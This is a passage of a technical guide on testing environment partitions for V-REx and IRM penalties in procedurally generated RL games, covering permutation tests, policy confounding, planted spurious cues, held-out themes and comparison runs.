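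Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when the model starts to do worse on held-back data from the training environments than on the data it trains on. The experimenter could hold back some of the 200 levels for this, but a 75% success rate measured on only 20 levels would have a standard error of nearly ten percentage points. The experimenter could also track the accuracy of a linear level classifier like the one described earlier. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), the classifier trains alongside the agent, but its gradients don't reach the agent, so it doesn't affect what the agent learns. Its accuracy will never fall to chance, but a steady rise suggests that the agent is memorising.

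The rule about timing comes from watching runs on a single image dataset, and Krueger and colleagues call it a hypothesis. For their control tasks, they chose to raise the penalty after 10,000 iterations, having tried 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 on the pole task.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* conjectures that if a model memorises one environment, its loss there falls below the average, the gradient factor turns negative, and training undoes the memorisation. This could work when the model memorises some environments more than others. But an agent that masters all its training levels at about the same pace never has a loss far below the average on any of them, so training does not undo what it has memorised.

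### Correlations that the agent creates

Some misleading patterns come from the agent's own behaviour and not from the level generator. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, it no longer needs to remember, because it can infer the right goal from its location.

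They define the problem by comparing what the agent observes with what would happen if someone placed it in a given situation. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the features that the agent uses in state $s$. The policy $\pi$ confounds them if, for some state and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The expression $\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s))$ means setting the features to those values and considering every state that shares them, including states the agent never visits. Under the learned policy, arriving at the green goal always earns +1. For an agent placed there regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1.

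To test for the habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. PPO agents' return on the icy maze rose during training, then fell once they had settled on their two routes. DQN, a method that learns from stored experience, kept its performance with a store of 100,000 steps but not with one of 10,000, unless it continued to take 10% random actions. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but not in another where the agent had to remember whether it had picked up a key.

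No partition of levels can reveal such a habit. If the agent takes the upper path for green in every level, its location predicts the correct goal perfectly in every level, so both penalties are zero, as they were for the cue W. The timer in *Sonic* is partly an example of this, because it indicates the agent's position only while the agent keeps its usual pace.

An experimenter could instead partition by behaviour. One environment would hold ordinary episodes, and the other would hold episodes in which a fifth of the actions are random. Location would remain a perfect guide in the first but sometimes fail in the second. The right action in a given state should be about the same in both, except where the agent must allow for a random slip, such as near a ledge. But adding random actions may fix the problem without any penalty, as it did in the icy maze, so it makes sense to try that first.

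### Shuffling the environment labels

A permutation test checks whether a partition produces a larger V-REx penalty than random grouping would. The experimenter takes a model trained without a penalty, records its average error on each level, and computes the penalty under the chosen partition. The experimenter then shuffles the environment labels across levels, keeping each environment the same size, and recomputes the penalty. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a penalty would typically arise by chance.

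In the 200-level example, the flower is wrong in 5 of the 100 levels of theme A and 25 of the 100 levels of theme B. After shuffling, each group of 100 has 15 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 by the earlier formula for random halves. The true split is 10 errors away from that average, or about four standard deviations, and only about one shuffle in 10,000 gives a penalty of 0.01 or more. With a fifth of the levels in the wrong environment, the penalty was 0.0036, which about 3% of shuffles reach. An experimenter who tries ten useless factors would therefore have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one with a penalty that large.

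The shuffle has to move whole levels, because frames from one level are correlated and shuffling them separately would make almost any partition look significant. The model must not have memorised the levels, so it should be tested on levels from outside the half it was trained on, as with the reference model for inferred environments. The test can't validate a partition that an algorithm chose using the same errors, because the algorithm has already searched for a large penalty.

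A significant result shows only that the environments differ. When the levels were grouped by difficulty, the causal cue was wrong in 10 easy levels and 40 hard ones. This split is almost five standard deviations from the shuffled average, so this harmful partition passes the test by a wider margin than the partition by theme. The experimenter therefore has to balance difficulty across the environments before running the test.

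*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) recommends instead measuring how much information the inputs carry about the environment label. It argues that a variance penalty has no effect unless the inputs predict that label. This condition seems too strict, because IRM works well with the environments in Colored MNIST, where the best possible guess of a training image's environment from its colour and shape is right only 52.5% of the time. The environments need to differ in how the features relate to the target, which the shuffle test measures more directly.

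### How different the environments need to be

A real difference between environments may still be too small for the penalty to work. Yoshida and Slavakis simulated a target with five causes and five effects. A single number set both the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. They trained on two environments and made them more similar. The table gives the average squared weight on the effects, which should be zero.

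| Settings of the two environments | IRMv1 | Improved penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The first row varied a lot between runs, but the trend is clear. The improved penalty, which the paper introduces, extrapolates from the training environments to more extreme ones. It helped least when the environments were most alike.

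The paper also reports that a low penalty at the end of training does not guarantee high test accuracy. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1's training penalty was almost zero during the last 50 epochs, but its test accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 68.1% for a variant of the paper's own method whose penalty stayed higher.

### Planting a cue

The experimenter can check the rest of the procedure by adding a spurious cue. For example, a small coloured square in the corner of the image could indicate the right path in 95% of theme A levels and 75% of theme B levels. After training agents with and without the penalty, the experimenter switches the square in otherwise identical frames and counts how often each agent's action changes. If the penalty works, the action should change much less often in the agent trained with it.

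It helps to plant the square at several strengths. If it's right in 95% of levels in one theme and 75% in the other, $\beta$ has to exceed 20 for the objective to favor the causal cue, as with the flower. At 90% and 80%, $\beta$ has to exceed 80. At 85% in both themes, the penalty should have no effect, so an agent that still ignores the square is probably doing so for some other reason, such as a penalty that makes it ignore everything.

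If the policy still relies on the square at every $\beta$, there may be too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their result on IRM to V-REx in the linear model. They show that when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions and the noise is equal across environments, some predictor that uses spurious features has a lower V-REx objective than the best invariant predictor at every penalty weight.

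Because the experimenter has tied the square's reliability to the partition, removing the square's influence shows that the loss, timing and penalty weight work, but not that the partition exposes any of the game's own spurious cues.

### Holding out a theme

That requires having the agent play levels where those cues may fail. The standard Procgen test doesn't guarantee such levels, because its new levels have the same themes as the training levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this test.

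*Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a modified Procgen to test agents on their training levels with new backgrounds and, separately, on new levels with the training backgrounds. An agent that fails only the first test probably depends on the backgrounds, while one that fails only the second has probably memorised layouts. An experimenter could also run the first test on the modified games of Roy and Konidaris described earlier, except Maze, where they note that the themes differ little visually.

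The cue has to be unreliable in the new theme. Otherwise an agent that follows the flower will still do well, and the penalty will look harmful. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. Their test sets don't change the spurious correlation in a way that hurts models relying on it, which is why ordinary training often scores best on them.

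Averaging over themes can also hide a failure. If the flower is right in 95% of levels in one held-out theme and 55% in another, its average is 75%, the same as the causal cue's. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that, in widely used benchmarks, averages over mixed test data conceal subsets where such failures occur. Each held-out theme should therefore have its own score.

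Testing in only one environment can also give a misleading ranking of methods. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues compared three IRM methods on Colored MNIST images where the colour disagreed with the label 90% of the time, which is the usual test. IRM-Game came first and IRMv1 last. When the colour disagreed less than 40% of the time, the order reversed. Over 19 settings from 5% to 95%, IRMv1 had the best average of the three. Ordinary training averaged 49.2%, with a gap of 90.7 points between its best and worst settings. An experimenter can run the same kind of sweep in a game with a planted cue by varying how often the square is right.

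### Runs to compare

A good score on the held-out theme means little without two comparison runs. The first should use the same training and balanced minibatches with $\beta = 0$, because giving environments equal weight can help by itself. The second should apply the full penalty to random groups of the same sizes. If the random groups do as well as the chosen partition, the penalty is acting as a general regularizer and the choice of partition isn't helping.

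All versions need equally careful tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tuned ordinary training carefully in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and found that it matched or beat the specialised methods on their image datasets. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing between trained models. The usual rule is to choose the model with the best score on validation data from the training environments. In the 200-level example, this would select $\beta = 0$, since the flower is right more often in those environments. A better rule is to choose $\beta$ on one held-out theme and report results on another, which requires at least four themes, two of them for training. Another option is to tune on a different game.

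An experimenter needs about 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the standard deviation between runs.

No published study seems to keep the penalty fixed and vary only the partition of game levels. The nearest comparison comes from image classification. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) started with Colored MNIST environments in which colour predicted the label with strengths of +90%, +80% and −90%, where a minus sign means the link is reversed. Adding an environment at +70% left accuracy on the −90% environment far below accuracy on the others. Adding one at −80% closed most of the gap. This suggests that a theme that reverses a cue helps much more than one that makes it slightly less reliable, but the experiment changed the training data as well as the environments.

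### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is small from the start and shuffling the labels hardly changes it | The environments don't differ in any cue the model uses | Try another factor and repeat the shuffle test |
| The penalty fades late in training while scores on new levels stall | The agent has memorised its levels | Track the level classifier and apply the penalty earlier |
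| The agent gets worse on easy levels and no better on hard ones | Difficulty differs between environments | Balance difficulty, or compare action errors on matched obstacles |
| The agent acts the same way everywhere soon after the penalty starts | The penalty came too early or is too strong | Delay it or lower its weight |
| The agent fails on a training level after a small push off its route | Policy confounding | Add random actions during training |
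| The planted square still controls the agent's actions | The penalty is too weak or too noisy, or there are too few environments | Vary $\beta$, use more episodes per level, then add a contrasting environment |
| Random groups work as well as the chosen ones | The benefit doesn't come from the partition | Compare both with $\beta = 0$ on a held-out theme |
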